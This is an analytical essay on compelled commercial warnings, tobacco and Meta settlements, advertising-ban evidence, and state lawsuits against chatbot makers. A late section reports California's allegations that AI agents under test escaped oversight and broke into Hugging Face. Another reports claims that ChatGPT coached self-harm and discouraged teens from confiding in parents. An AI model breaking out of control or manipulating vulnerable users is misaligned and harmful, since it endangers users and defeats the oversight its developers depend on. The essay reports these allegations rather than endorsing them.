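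The lenient standard covers only some disclosures. The Congressional Research Service's *Assessing Commercial Disclosure* notes that the Court was considering "factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service. The Court did not explain what "uncontroversial" meant, and Fowler's *The "Uncontroversial" Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures* describes the law as unsettled. A statement might be controversial because experts doubt it, or because it is true but concerns a subject on which people bitterly disagree.

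### Where the standard stops

The U.S. Supreme Court took the second possibility seriously in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018), usually called NIFLA. California had required notices from pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion. Licensed centres had to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and give a telephone number. Unlicensed centres had to say that they were not licensed medical facilities.

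The first notice was accurate, but the Court refused to apply the Zauderer standard because the notice described the state's services instead of the centre's own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". According to Stenz's *The Demise of Zauderer* (2019), some lower courts had previously asked only whether a disclosure was true.

The second notice is more relevant to AI assistants because it stated a simple fact about the centre itself, but the Court still ruled against it. The Court found that California had not shown that people were mistaking unlicensed centres for clinics. It also found the rule too burdensome. For example, a centre with a two-word billboard might have had to add a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. The Court said it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, but did not specify which ones.

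### Seventeen years of litigation over cigarette pictures

The Tobacco Control Act of 2009 listed nine new text warnings for cigarettes, such as "Cigarettes cause cancer", and required the FDA to add colour pictures. The warnings were to cover the top half of the front and back of each pack and at least a fifth of each advertisement. No pack sold in the United States has yet had to carry these warnings.

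In 2011 the FDA chose its first nine pictures for cigarette warnings and added the number of a quit-smoking helpline, saying that it aimed to reduce smoking. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in 2012 because the agency had not shown that the pictures would reduce smoking. The judges also thought that some of the pictures, including one of a crying woman, were meant to stir emotion rather than convey facts.

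The agency issued a new rule in March 2020 with more realistic pictures, including damaged lungs and feet blackened by poor blood flow. It now wanted the public to understand the risks better, and expressly denied that the purpose was to make people quit. A Texas judge blocked this rule too, but in March 2024 the Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, found that it did not violate the First Amendment. "The warnings are both factual and uncontroversial," Judge Jerry Smith wrote, as Fox News reported. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal.

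The companies then won on other grounds. Congress had listed nine warnings, but the FDA rewrote most of them and required eleven in its new rule. The Texas judge postponed the rule, and on 18 August 2026 the Fifth Circuit agreed that the FDA had probably exceeded its powers (Willett, 2026, *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*). In a separate case in August 2025, a Georgia judge had cancelled the whole rule because the FDA had not shown the public important data while writing it. The FDA's appeal was pending when the Fifth Circuit ruled. Cigarette packs still carry the older text warnings.

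The FDA's change of aim helped it on the free speech question, because it is easier to show that a picture teaches people something than that it makes them quit. But Willett also reasoned that a delay would do little harm, because the rule was only supposed to inform people. A legislature writing a warning for AI assistants would face the same choice between informing people and changing their behavior.

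### What warnings change

Researchers have good evidence that pictures in warnings attract attention. *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings* (Noar and colleagues, 2016) combined 37 experiments with 33,613 participants. Pictures did better than text on 20 of 25 outcomes, including attention, emotional reactions and intentions to quit. However, eight of the outcomes measured how effective participants thought the warnings were, which is weak evidence about what they would do.

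In *Effect of Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings on Changes in Smoking Behavior*, Brewer and colleagues (2016) put either picture or text warnings on the packs of 2,149 adult smokers in California and North Carolina for four weeks. In the picture group 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% in the text group. At the end, 5.7% of the picture group and 3.8% of the text group had not smoked for at least a week. Many of these people probably started again, and four weeks is too short to show whether smokers get used to the pictures.

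*Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs* (Strong and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer trial, in which 357 smokers in San Diego received cigarettes for three months in packs with picture warnings, plain packs or ordinary American packs. The pictures made cigarettes less appealing but did not reduce smoking. This is consistent with the small effect on quitting in Brewer's larger trial, because an effect of that size would amount to only two or three smokers in a group of about 120.

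Natural experiments, in which researchers study a real change in policy, cover more people but are harder to interpret. Canada began requiring picture warnings in 2001. In 2011 the FDA used Canadian data to estimate that pictures would reduce the American smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, an effect it could not distinguish from zero. This estimate badly weakened its case in the D.C. Circuit. Huang, Chaloupka and Fong (2014), in *Cigarette graphic warning labels and smoking prevalence in Canada*, used the United States as a comparison and estimated that the warnings reduced the Canadian smoking rate by 2.9 to 4.7 percentage points. Smoking was already declining and cigarette taxes were changing, so the estimates depend heavily on what researchers assume would have happened without the pictures.

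There is also some evidence from alcohol. In 2017 researchers began putting bright labels on drinks at the government liquor store in Whitehorse, in Canada's Yukon territory. The first labels included a cancer warning, which the territory withdrew after about a month when alcohol companies objected. *The Effects of Alcohol Warning Labels on Population Alcohol Consumption* (Zhao et al., 2020) found that sales of labelled drinks fell by 6.6% per person while sales of unlabelled drinks rose by 6.9%. A general fall in drinking is unlikely to explain this difference, but the labels were used in only one shop in a small city.

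Critics of warnings argue that most people already know the risks and soon stop reading the label. Companies may benefit from warnings, as cigarette makers did when they used the 1965 warning to defend themselves against lawsuits by sick smokers. A government can also require a warning so that it appears to be acting while it avoids stricter measures.

Supporters can reply that a small effect is worthwhile when a warning costs little and reaches millions of people. If picture warnings made even one smoker in 200 quit for good, that would be 5,000 in every million smokers. I think this reply works for large pictures on cigarette packs, which a daily smoker sees thousands of times a year.

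 It is weaker for a small line of text that people dismiss with a tap.

### Warnings on social media

In 2024 Vivek Murthy, then the US Surgeon General, called for warning labels on social media, citing research that linked heavy use to poor mental health in young people. Colorado, Minnesota, California and New York have passed laws requiring some kind of warning.

Colorado's law covers platforms with more than 100,000 users in the state. They must give users under 18 research-backed information about how social media affects the developing brain and young people's health. A platform can design its own notice under state standards or use a pop-up. The pop-up appears after an hour's use in a day or during use between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and returns at least every half hour.

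NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and YouTube, sued. In November 2025 Judge William Martínez blocked the requirement in *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado, 2025). He held that the Zauderer standard applies only to commercial speech, and that a statement about social media and children's health is not commercial. Colorado therefore had to satisfy strict scrutiny by showing that its rule was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Martínez accepted that protecting children was such an interest, but suggested that the state could encourage voluntary notices or warn children itself, according to *Federal court pauses Colorado law requiring social media warnings for younger users* (CPR News, 2025).

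Martínez's order treats the notices as non-commercial partly because platforms have no economic motive to display them. That reason is too broad. It would apply to almost any compelled warning, since companies rarely want to discourage their own customers.

Colorado appealed, and Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia supported it in Purser and Middleton's *Brief for Amici Curiae State of Utah, 42 Other States*. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, sided with NetChoice and called the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial", according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). Colorado dropped the appeal on 2 December 2026, according to WLF's *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026), so the appeals court will not settle the question in this case.

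In Minnesota, adults as well as children must acknowledge a pop-up warning before they can see any posts on social media. MPR News' *Pop-up warnings on social media?* (2026) gives the wording. The warning opens with a notice that the state requires it, followed by a statement that "some studies have shown" a link between too much social media use and symptoms such as anxiety and depression. It also includes the number of a crisis line.

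This wording is careful, because some studies have found such a link and a link need not mean that social media causes the symptoms. But many readers will assume that it does, and NetChoice calls the subject "highly controversial" in a complaint quoted in MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026). Minnesota replies in *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) that tobacco companies also used the First Amendment to fight warnings. The law was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, but the state agreed not to enforce it until the judge had ruled on its motion to dismiss.

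California's Assembly Bill 56, passed in 2025, requires platforms to show warnings to minors from 1 January 2027. A warning must appear when a minor first opens the app each day, again after three hours of use, and every hour after that. The later warnings must fill at least three-quarters of the screen for 30 seconds. The text attributes its claim to the Surgeon General, so it is literally accurate even if the Surgeon General was wrong.

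New York's social media law requires warnings about addictive features, such as endless feeds. NetChoice challenged it in mid-November 2026, arguing that it makes companies "speak the state's preferred message", according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*.

### Reminders from chatbots

Most notices required of chatbots are much simpler. New York requires AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The notice must appear at the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, and at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California's Senate Bill 243 (2025) requires a similar notice from companion chatbots if a reasonable person might think they were talking to a human. Under the same law, the chatbots must also give users known to be minors a reminder every three hours to take a break. Washington will require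 repeated reminders from January 2027, and Utah already requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

The Colorado order quotes a test from a 2024 Fifth Circuit case about health warnings on pornographic websites. Under that test, a statement is uncontroversial if nobody disputes its truth in good faith on the evidence and it is not integral to a live political or moral debate. The table applies this test to several notices.

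| Notice | Required by | Agreed fact or disputed claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes cause cancer | Federal tobacco law | Agreed fact about health |
| You are talking to AI, not a person | New York, California, Washington and Utah | Agreed fact about the product |
| Take a break | California, for minors | Neither, because it is advice |
| Companion chatbots may not suit some minors | California | A judgement about risk, though a cautious one |
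| Studies link too much social media use to anxiety and depression | Minnesota | Disputed, because it implies a health risk that researchers still debate |

The notice that a chatbot is AI should therefore be the easiest to defend, because it describes the company's own product, as did the Ohio rule about court costs in Zauderer. California's version is especially close to that rule because it applies only where someone might be misled. New York's applies even when the user could not be confused, so a company could cite the case of the unlicensed pregnancy centres and argue that the problem is hypothetical. But one line of text every three hours is a much lighter burden than the centres' notice, which was required in 13 languages.

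Small changes in wording could make the notice harder to defend. If the notice also had to state that chatbots have no feelings, the legislature would be taking a side in a philosophical debate. A warning that long conversations cause loneliness would require much better evidence than researchers now have.

The notices that are easiest to defend in court may have the least effect. Someone who pays for an AI companion almost certainly knows that it is software, and may become attached to it anyway. A user who chats for twenty minutes at a time will never see the three-hour reminder. People in very long conversations, who may need an interruption most, will see it, but the cigarette trials cannot show whether they will then stop talking.

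## Lawsuits and settlements that restrict marketing

Meta belongs to NetChoice, the trade association that went to court to stop states from making social media companies show warnings to teenagers. In August 2026, Meta settled a lawsuit by agreeing to lock teenagers out of Instagram and Facebook overnight, a much greater intrusion than a warning. Cigarette and vape companies have also given up some kinds of advertising in settlements, and several states are now suing OpenAI.

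### Why a company can agree to more than a legislature can impose

A company can agree in a settlement to advertising limits that the First Amendment might bar a government from imposing. It usually does so in exchange for protection from a very large penalty. In their 1998 settlement, the cigarette makers acknowledged that some of the terms might otherwise raise constitutional objections, and waived the right to make them.

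A judge can turn a settlement into a court order, called a consent decree or consent judgment. In a 1986 case about the Cleveland fire department, the Supreme Court held that a consent decree may go further than anything the judge could have ordered after a trial. In Massachusetts, for example, the big cigarette companies had already taken down their billboards under a settlement when the Court struck down the state's ban on outdoor tobacco advertising near schools in 2001.

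A settlement binds only the companies that sign it, so a new competitor can still use the marketing practices the others gave up. Settlements also let attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, write rules for an industry without a legislative vote. A company facing a claim for billions of dollars may accept terms it considers unconstitutional because fighting them is too risky. This pressure is a legitimate objection to settlements, though a weaker one when the state has good evidence that the company broke the law.

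### The Master Settlement Agreement

In 1994 Mississippi sued the cigarette companies to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers, and most other states followed. The companies offered a national settlement in 1997, but it needed an act of Congress, and the bill failed in the Senate the next year. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately. In November 1998 the other 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories signed the Master Settlement Agreement with Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard.

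The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years and to continue annual payments indefinitely. The payments rise with inflation and fall with cigarette sales, so the states have a financial interest in people continuing to smoke. If national shipments halved, a payment would fall by 49%, before other adjustments. The states can spend the money on anything, including roads.

The main marketing limits were these:

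- The companies may not target people under 18, directly or indirectly, in any advertising or promotion.
- They may not use cartoons. The agreement names Joe Camel, a cartoon camel that R.J. Reynolds had already retired, but it lets the company keep the ordinary camel on its packs.
- They had to remove their advertisements from billboards, stadiums and public transport within about five months. Until the leases ran out, states could use the space for anti-smoking messages at the companies' expense.
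- They may not sell or give away caps, T-shirts and other goods with cigarette brand names.
- They may not pay for their brands to appear in films or on television.
- Each company may have only one brand-name sponsorship a year, and it cannot be a concert or a major team sport.

The companies also dissolved the Tobacco Institute, their lobbying group, and paid for the foundation now called Truth Initiative.

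The agreement did not limit price discounts, and it still allowed magazine advertising and shop displays. The major manufacturers spent more than twice as much on marketing in 2003 as in 1998, mainly because of those discounts.

Each state can enforce the agreement in its own courts. Most of the terms, such as the restrictions on billboards, are easy to check, but the ban on targeting young people requires a judgement about the audience. In 2002 a California judge fined R.J. Reynolds $20 million over its magazine advertisements, which had reached teenagers about as often as young adults. An appeals court ordered the judge to reconsider the fine but agreed that this was indirect targeting, which meant that a company could break the agreement even if none of its advertisements were written for children.

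### Cigarette companies that did not sign

The four companies had to raise their prices to pay for the settlement, so a competitor that stayed out could undercut them. The agreement dealt with this in two ways. Small companies that joined quickly could keep roughly their existing market share without making payments on it. The states passed laws requiring companies that refused to join to make a deposit on each cigarette sold, which came to about 38 cents a pack from 2007, before adjusting for inflation. The money stays in an escrow account for 25 years in case the state wins a judgment against the company.

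The agreement gave states a strong reason to pass and enforce these laws. For example, if the companies that signed lose seven percentage points of market share compared with 1997, largely because of the settlement, the agreement ignores the first two points and reduces the annual payment by 3% for each of the other five, or 15% in total. A state that has diligently enforced its escrow law is exempt from the reduction, and the states that have not must absorb its share.

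Small manufacturers and importers complained that this arrangement protected a cartel. Federal appeals courts rejected their antitrust claims, but their economic complaint is partly justified. The escrow laws reduced the price advantage of companies that nobody had accused of deceiving smokers. Without those laws, however, the settlement would have shifted sales to cheaper brands that had not agreed to restrict their marketing.

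### The 2006 racketeering judgment

The federal government, which had not joined the 1998 settlement, sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under a law written to fight organised crime. It alleged that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public. After a nine-month trial, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled for the government in August 2006. She found that the companies had lied about the dangers of smoking, about nicotine addiction and about their marketing to young people. She also found that they were likely to keep deceiving the public despite their promises to the states.

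Kessler could not take away the $280 billion in past profits that the government had sought, because an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the racketeering law allowed only remedies that prevent future violations. She instead banned descriptions such as "light" and "low tar", which falsely suggested that some cigarettes were safer, and ordered the companies to publish corrective statements on five subjects. One of the final statements says that smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans every day.

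The companies fought over the wording for years. In 2015 the appeals court removed a line saying they had deliberately deceived the public, because the line addressed past misconduct instead of preventing more. The statements appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, more than eleven years after the judgment. By then, many Americans no longer read a newspaper or watched the networks. Signs in shops followed in 2023.

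Unlike a settlement, this judgment did not require the companies' consent, but the government had to prove its case, and the remedies had to address the wrongdoing it proved. A court that found an AI company had lied about its assistant's safety could order the company to stop and to correct its false claims, but it would have much more trouble justifying a ban on truthful billboards.

### Juul's settlements over youth marketing

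Juul Labs launched its e-cigarette in 2015 with bright colours, young models and free samples at parties. States later accused it of marketing to teenagers. Massachusetts alleged that the company bought advertising on children's websites, including Nickelodeon's and Cartoon Network's. North Carolina settled for $40 million in 2021. Juul agreed to pay $438.5 million to 33 states and Puerto Rico in September 2022, and $462 million to six more states and the District of Columbia in April 2023. It did not admit wrongdoing.

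The 2022 agreement with Juul copied much of the tobacco settlement, including the bans on cartoons, billboards, branded goods and paid product placement. It also covered newer methods, barring Juul from paying influencers and from advertising on social media except through testimonials from people over 35. Juul could not show anyone under 35 in its marketing, or advertise in a medium unless 85% of the audience was adult. The American beer and spirits codes set that threshold at 73.8%.

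These are some of the strictest marketing limits any American company has accepted, but they came late. Juul, once the market leader, had stopped its broadcast, print and digital advertising in 2019, and by 2021 the disposable brand Puff Bar was more popular than Juul among high-school students who vaped. The settlements did not bind Puff Bar or contain anything like the escrow laws, so they did little about the brands that succeeded Juul.

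AI assistants change at least as quickly as vapes. If a state takes five years to settle with one company, that company's users may have moved to another assistant by then.

### What Meta agreed to in August 2026

In 2023 a group of states sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the company had designed features that made children use its platforms compulsively, had misled the public about the risks, and had illegally collected data from children under 13. The first trial, involving four of the states, began on 18 August 2026. Those states wanted changes to the platforms and roughly $200 billion in penalties (Calvert, 2026, *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*).

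Meta settled in the second week. Bansal and Hendrix (2026) report in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* that the company reached agreement with 52 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia, and admitted no wrongdoing. A federal judge signed the consent judgment on 26 August, the day the parties filed it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits.

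Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion over ten years under a multistate settlement. A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to AEI's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026). The Wisconsin Department of Justice (2026) called the multistate deal the largest state consumer protection settlement with a single company, apart from the tobacco settlements. But the maximum payment averages $1.7 billion a year, about 1% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

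The product changes matter more to teenagers. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones. Meta will limit users under 18 to two hours a day and block them from using the apps between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent changes these settings. It will by default block notifications to them at night and during school hours, hide like counts on posts and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must offer them a feed that does not use their personal data to choose posts.

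Meta also has a year to introduce a system that distinguishes children under 13, teenagers and adults with a required level of accuracy. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, data and internal documents. The auditor can report concerns directly to a committee of attorneys general, and Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness. But Jeff Allen of the non-profit Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may never see the results.

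### Advertising and the terms that depend on Meta's rivals

None of the changes on California's list restricts paid advertising. Meta can still promote Instagram to teenagers on television and show them other companies' advertisements in the app, though the time limit leaves less time for those advertisements. The settlement does forbid false or misleading statements about the platforms' safety features. This adds little to the existing law on deception, except that such a statement would now violate a court order as well as a statute.

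The limit on notifications is the closest the settlement comes to a marketing rule. When Meta notifies a 15-year-old that a friend has posted a photograph, it is promoting continued use of its own product. Because Meta agreed to stop sending these notifications at certain hours, the states did not have to argue about whether they were advertisements or whether the First Amendment protected them. A similar term could stop a companion chatbot from sending teenagers messages at midnight telling them it misses them.

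Gioino (2026) reports in *Don't praise Meta 'for what the court orders them to do'* that about $12.1 billion of the money is guaranteed. Meta owes the remaining $5 billion or so only if its competitors accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments. Calvert identifies these competitors as TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, while Bansal and Hendrix also include Snap. If the competitors do both, the daily limit for teenagers on Meta's apps will fall to one hour and the overnight block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

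Meta has reason to want this condition because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. Meta then loses users, but the teenager spends just as long on a phone. Cigarette companies had a similar problem in 1969, when none of them wanted to be the only one to stop advertising on television. The condition also gives the states a financial incentive of about $5 billion to pursue Meta's competitors.

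Calvert reports that some critics call this "regulatory capture via litigation" and argue that the First Amendment would prevent a legislature from requiring some of the changes. They are probably right about the law, but Meta chose to settle rather than let a jury decide, and a parent can lift the most restrictive limits. The charge of regulatory capture is more convincing for the conditional terms, because Meta could introduce a one-hour limit without TikTok's agreement if it believes the limit is better for teenagers.

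### The tobacco and Meta settlements compared

The terms of the Meta settlement are very different from those of the tobacco settlement. The two are more alike in the sums and the number of states involved, and newspapers called the Meta settlement social media's "Big Tobacco" moment.

| Term | Cigarette companies, 1998 | Meta, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Money | About $206 billion over 25 years, then annual payments indefinitely | Up to $17.1 billion over ten years |
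| What changes the amount | Inflation, cigarette sales and market share | Whether competitors accept similar terms |
| Length of the restrictions | Permanent | Ten years |
| Protection of under-18s | No marketing aimed at them | Default limits on when and how long they use the apps |
| Advertising media | No billboards, stadium or transport advertisements | No medium closed |
| Images | No cartoons in advertising | No cosmetic surgery filters for under-18s |
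| Branded goods | Banned | No equivalent |
| Messages to existing customers | Few limits on messages to adults | No notifications to under-18s at night or in school hours, by default |
| False claims | No misrepresentation of health effects | No deceptive statements about safety features |
| Competitors outside the deal | Escrow deposits under state laws | No new duties |
| Monitoring | Enforcement by each state in its courts | Independent auditor, with enforcement by the court |
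| Use of the money | States decide | Partly earmarked for young people's mental health and similar purposes |

The cigarette companies restricted their advertising but didn't change their product, while Meta did the opposite. Meta's approach makes some sense, because most American teenagers already know about Instagram, and the states' complaint was about what happened after they joined. ChatGPT is in a similar position, with more than a billion weekly users, so a state worried about excessive use of assistants would probably gain more from terms about reminders and late-night messages than from a ban on billboards.

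The two settlements also treat competitors differently. In 1998 the states imposed a cost on tobacco companies that didn't join, whereas Meta's competitors can decline to join without paying, although they risk being sued. The tobacco approach is much more reliable, but it required new laws in nearly every state, and courts would more closely scrutinize a law that charged a company for refusing to limit its speech.

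### State lawsuits against chatbot companies

States had begun suing chatbot companies before Meta settled. Utah sued Snap in June 2025, partly over its My AI chatbot, and Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026 over alleged harm to children. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states followed on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts under its consumer protection laws.

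These cases combine two kinds of allegation. A state may allege that the company made false statements about its product, which is an ordinary deception claim. It may also allege that the product itself behaves harmfully, which requires a different legal theory and raises the unsettled question of whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. The second kind is also much harder to remedy, because a company can quickly withdraw a false statement but can't easily change how a chatbot talks to millions of people.

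The eight states allege that OpenAI's statements deceived adults. "OpenAI is hurting kids and they are lying to Iowans," Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, said in a statement quoted in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Most of the allegations Levy describes concern the chatbot's behaviour. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to commit suicide or hurt others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends.

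Iowa also alleges that ChatGPT pretends to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. This allegation fits partly in both categories. If a human salesman faked sympathy to keep a lonely customer talking, a court could treat this as a deceptive sales practice. ChatGPT's sympathetic tone may also keep lonely users talking, but it is part of how the product answers questions, and OpenAI did not write each reply.

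The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT already has protections for teenagers, including safeguards against content about self-harm and violence, and reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. The company also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on it.

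That average is reassuring about most teenagers but is weak evidence about the ones in the lawsuits. Suppose 95% of teenage users spent five minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent three hours. The average would still be under 14 minutes. OpenAI could address this by publishing how many teenagers use ChatGPT for more than an hour or two a day.

OpenAI also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta made much the same argument about social media. If OpenAI settles, it will probably ask for terms that depend on what Google, Anthropic and Character.AI do.

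### California's lawsuit over OpenAI's safety claims

California's case, filed in November 2026, concerns the testing of unreleased models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

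The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public with assurances that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Separately, it alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, removed safeguards it uses in its public products, and ignored or missed signs that the agents had escaped. The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on these allegations.

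California is suing OpenAI under its unfair competition law, which covers misleading advertising, and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms the community. It wants civil penalties, an injunction and an order requiring OpenAI to remove the alleged danger. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. California treats this as evidence of poor monitoring, but OpenAI's account may also help it answer the claim that it ignored the warning signs.

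The deception claim could affect how AI companies market themselves, because many advertise their caution. OpenAI may argue that the assurances were not material to consumers because hardly anyone chooses a chatbot based on how its maker tests unreleased models. If California wins, companies will have good reason to check such statements more carefully, but also a reason to say less about safety. That would leave the public worse informed unless the law required companies to disclose safety information.

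The nuisance claim is broader because it does not depend on anything OpenAI said. State courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends beyond its traditional uses, such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioid painkillers, holding that the state's nuisance law did not cover making and selling a legal product. California's courts have been more receptive, and in 2017 an appeals court there upheld nuisance liability for companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes.

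## Whether advertising restrictions reduce use and harm

The 1998 tobacco settlement removed cigarette advertisements from American billboards, but this alone does not show that anyone smoked less. In *Tobacco Advertising: Economic Theory and International Evidence*, the economists Saffer and Chaloupka (1999) predicted that removing billboard advertisements would probably not change advertising spending or tobacco use much, while a comprehensive ban could cut tobacco consumption by 6.3%. Other economists think that even a comprehensive ban does not reduce consumption. The disagreement has lasted decades, largely because the effect of an advertising ban is hard to measure.

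### Winning customers and enlarging the market

A cigarette advertisement can persuade a smoker to change brands, or persuade someone to start smoking or smoke more. Suppose two brands have 50 smokers each, and each brand's advertisements win five smokers from the other. There are still 100 smokers, so banning the advertisements would save both companies money without improving anyone's health. If the advertisements also persuaded three non-smokers to start, a ban would prevent that.

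Tobacco companies' advertising budgets suggest that they compete hard for each other's customers. *The Effect of Advertising on Tobacco and Alcohol Consumption* (Saffer, 2003) reports that tobacco and alcohol companies spent about 6 to 9% of their sales revenue on advertising, compared with about 3% for the average American company. These industries have a few large companies that would rather compete through advertising than start a price war. But advertising aimed at a rival's customers can also recruit new smokers.

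A ban might reduce smoking even if advertising only moved customers between brands. Tremblay and Tremblay argue in *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking* that a ban weakens competition, which raises prices, and that people then buy fewer cigarettes. But prices could also fall if companies put the money they saved on advertising into discounts, as American cigarette makers partly did.

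### Why the effect is hard to measure

Researchers cannot choose at random which countries ban advertising, so they compare countries that made different choices, or the same country before and after a ban, and either comparison can mislead.

Spending on advertising often rises because demand has risen. Suppose a company always spends 7% of its expected sales on advertising, and rising incomes lift those sales from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. Its advertising budget grows from $70 million to $77 million. Sales and advertising have risen together, but advertising did not cause the increase in sales.

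Changes in demand can also affect whether governments ban advertising. Nelson (2003), in *Cigarette Demand, Structural Change, and Advertising Bans*, argues that smoking fell first, especially among men, and that this made it politically easier to restrict cigarette advertising. If so, a simple comparison attributes to the ban a decline that had already begun. The relationship may be reversed for alcohol. In *Alcohol Consumption and Alcohol Advertising Bans* (2000), Saffer found that a fall in drinking made governments less likely to pass new bans and more likely to drop old ones. Countries with bans would then tend to be those with heavier drinking, and a simple comparison would make the bans look less effective than they are.

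Governments also tend to pass several measures at once. Finland banned tobacco advertising in 1977, and one study estimated that consumption was 7% lower afterwards than it would otherwise have been. But Finland had introduced other tobacco controls at about the same time, and the study could not separate their effects from the ban's. The American broadcast ban also removed most of the free anti-smoking messages, which could hide a benefit from the ban. If a study finds no change in smoking after 1971, the ban may have reduced smoking while the loss of those messages increased it.

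Some effects of a ban may also take many years to appear. If advertising mainly makes smoking seem normal, removing it will not make many smokers quit right away. Yet most studies record a ban only as in force or not, as Quentin, Neubauer and colleagues (2007) point out in *Advertising bans as a means of tobacco control policy*.

Studies of advertising spending avoid some of these problems, but they can miss advertising's effect when spending changes only slightly. *The impact of tobacco advertising bans on consumption in developing countries* (Blecher, 2008) lists 35 single-country studies of tobacco advertising spending. Eighteen found no significant effect on consumption, and 17 found that advertising increased it. Saffer has a good explanation for the studies that found no effect. Each extra advertisement adds less than the one before, so when companies already advertise heavily, a small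 change in their budgets hardly affects sales. A fall in national spending from $300 million to $290 million is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if spending fell to zero.

Local advertising varies much more, and Saffer reports that studies of local markets generally find that advertising raises consumption. These studies are not conclusive either, since companies may choose to advertise where people already smoke or drink a lot.

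### What happens when one medium closes

A small example shows why the number of media closed to advertising matters. Suppose a company has an advertising budget of 100 and can use four equally effective media. In each medium, its extra sales equal the square root of what it spends there. The company does best by spending 25 in each medium, which produces extra sales of 5 in each and 20 in total.

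If the government bans advertising in one medium, the company divides its 100 equally among the other three. Each gets about 33.3 and produces about 5.8, for a total of about 17.3.

| Media closed | Spending in each open medium | Total response | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 20 | 0% |
| One | 33.3 | 17.3 | 13% |
| Two | 50 | 14.1 | 29% |
| Three | 100 | 10 | 50% |
| Four | 0 | 0 | 100% |

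Closing the last medium achieves as much as closing the other three together. Even if the total response to advertising fell to zero, people would still buy cigarettes for other reasons. If advertising accounted for a tenth of all sales, closing only one of the four media would reduce total sales by 1.3%, which a study of national sales could easily miss.

The example assumes that the company keeps its budget at 100 and can move the money freely between media. If it saved the 25 it had been spending in the closed medium, the response would fall to 15 instead of 17.3. If it raised its budget to about 133, the response would return to 20. The example also assumes that the response in each medium grows with the square root of spending. If each unit of spending produced the same response, closing three media would make no difference, because the company could get the same total response by spending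 its whole budget in the one that remained.

The example also leaves out discounts, free samples and other promotions. If companies can use a fifth outlet that works as well as the other four, closing all four still leaves a response of 10. For an AI assistant, that outlet might be the company's own app, where the company can send reminders to existing users without buying advertisements.

After the 1998 settlement ended tobacco billboard advertising, tobacco companies advertised and promoted more in shops, according to research described to the US government's Interagency Committee on Smoking and Health. Cigarette advertising in magazines also increased, particularly in those with many young readers.

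### Tobacco: what the older studies found

Quentin and colleagues reviewed 24 studies that tracked tobacco or cigarette consumption over time. Eighteen estimated that an advertising ban had reduced consumption, but only ten of these reductions were statistically significant, meaning they were unlikely to be due to chance. Three estimated increases, none of them significant, and the direction of the effect was unclear in the other three.

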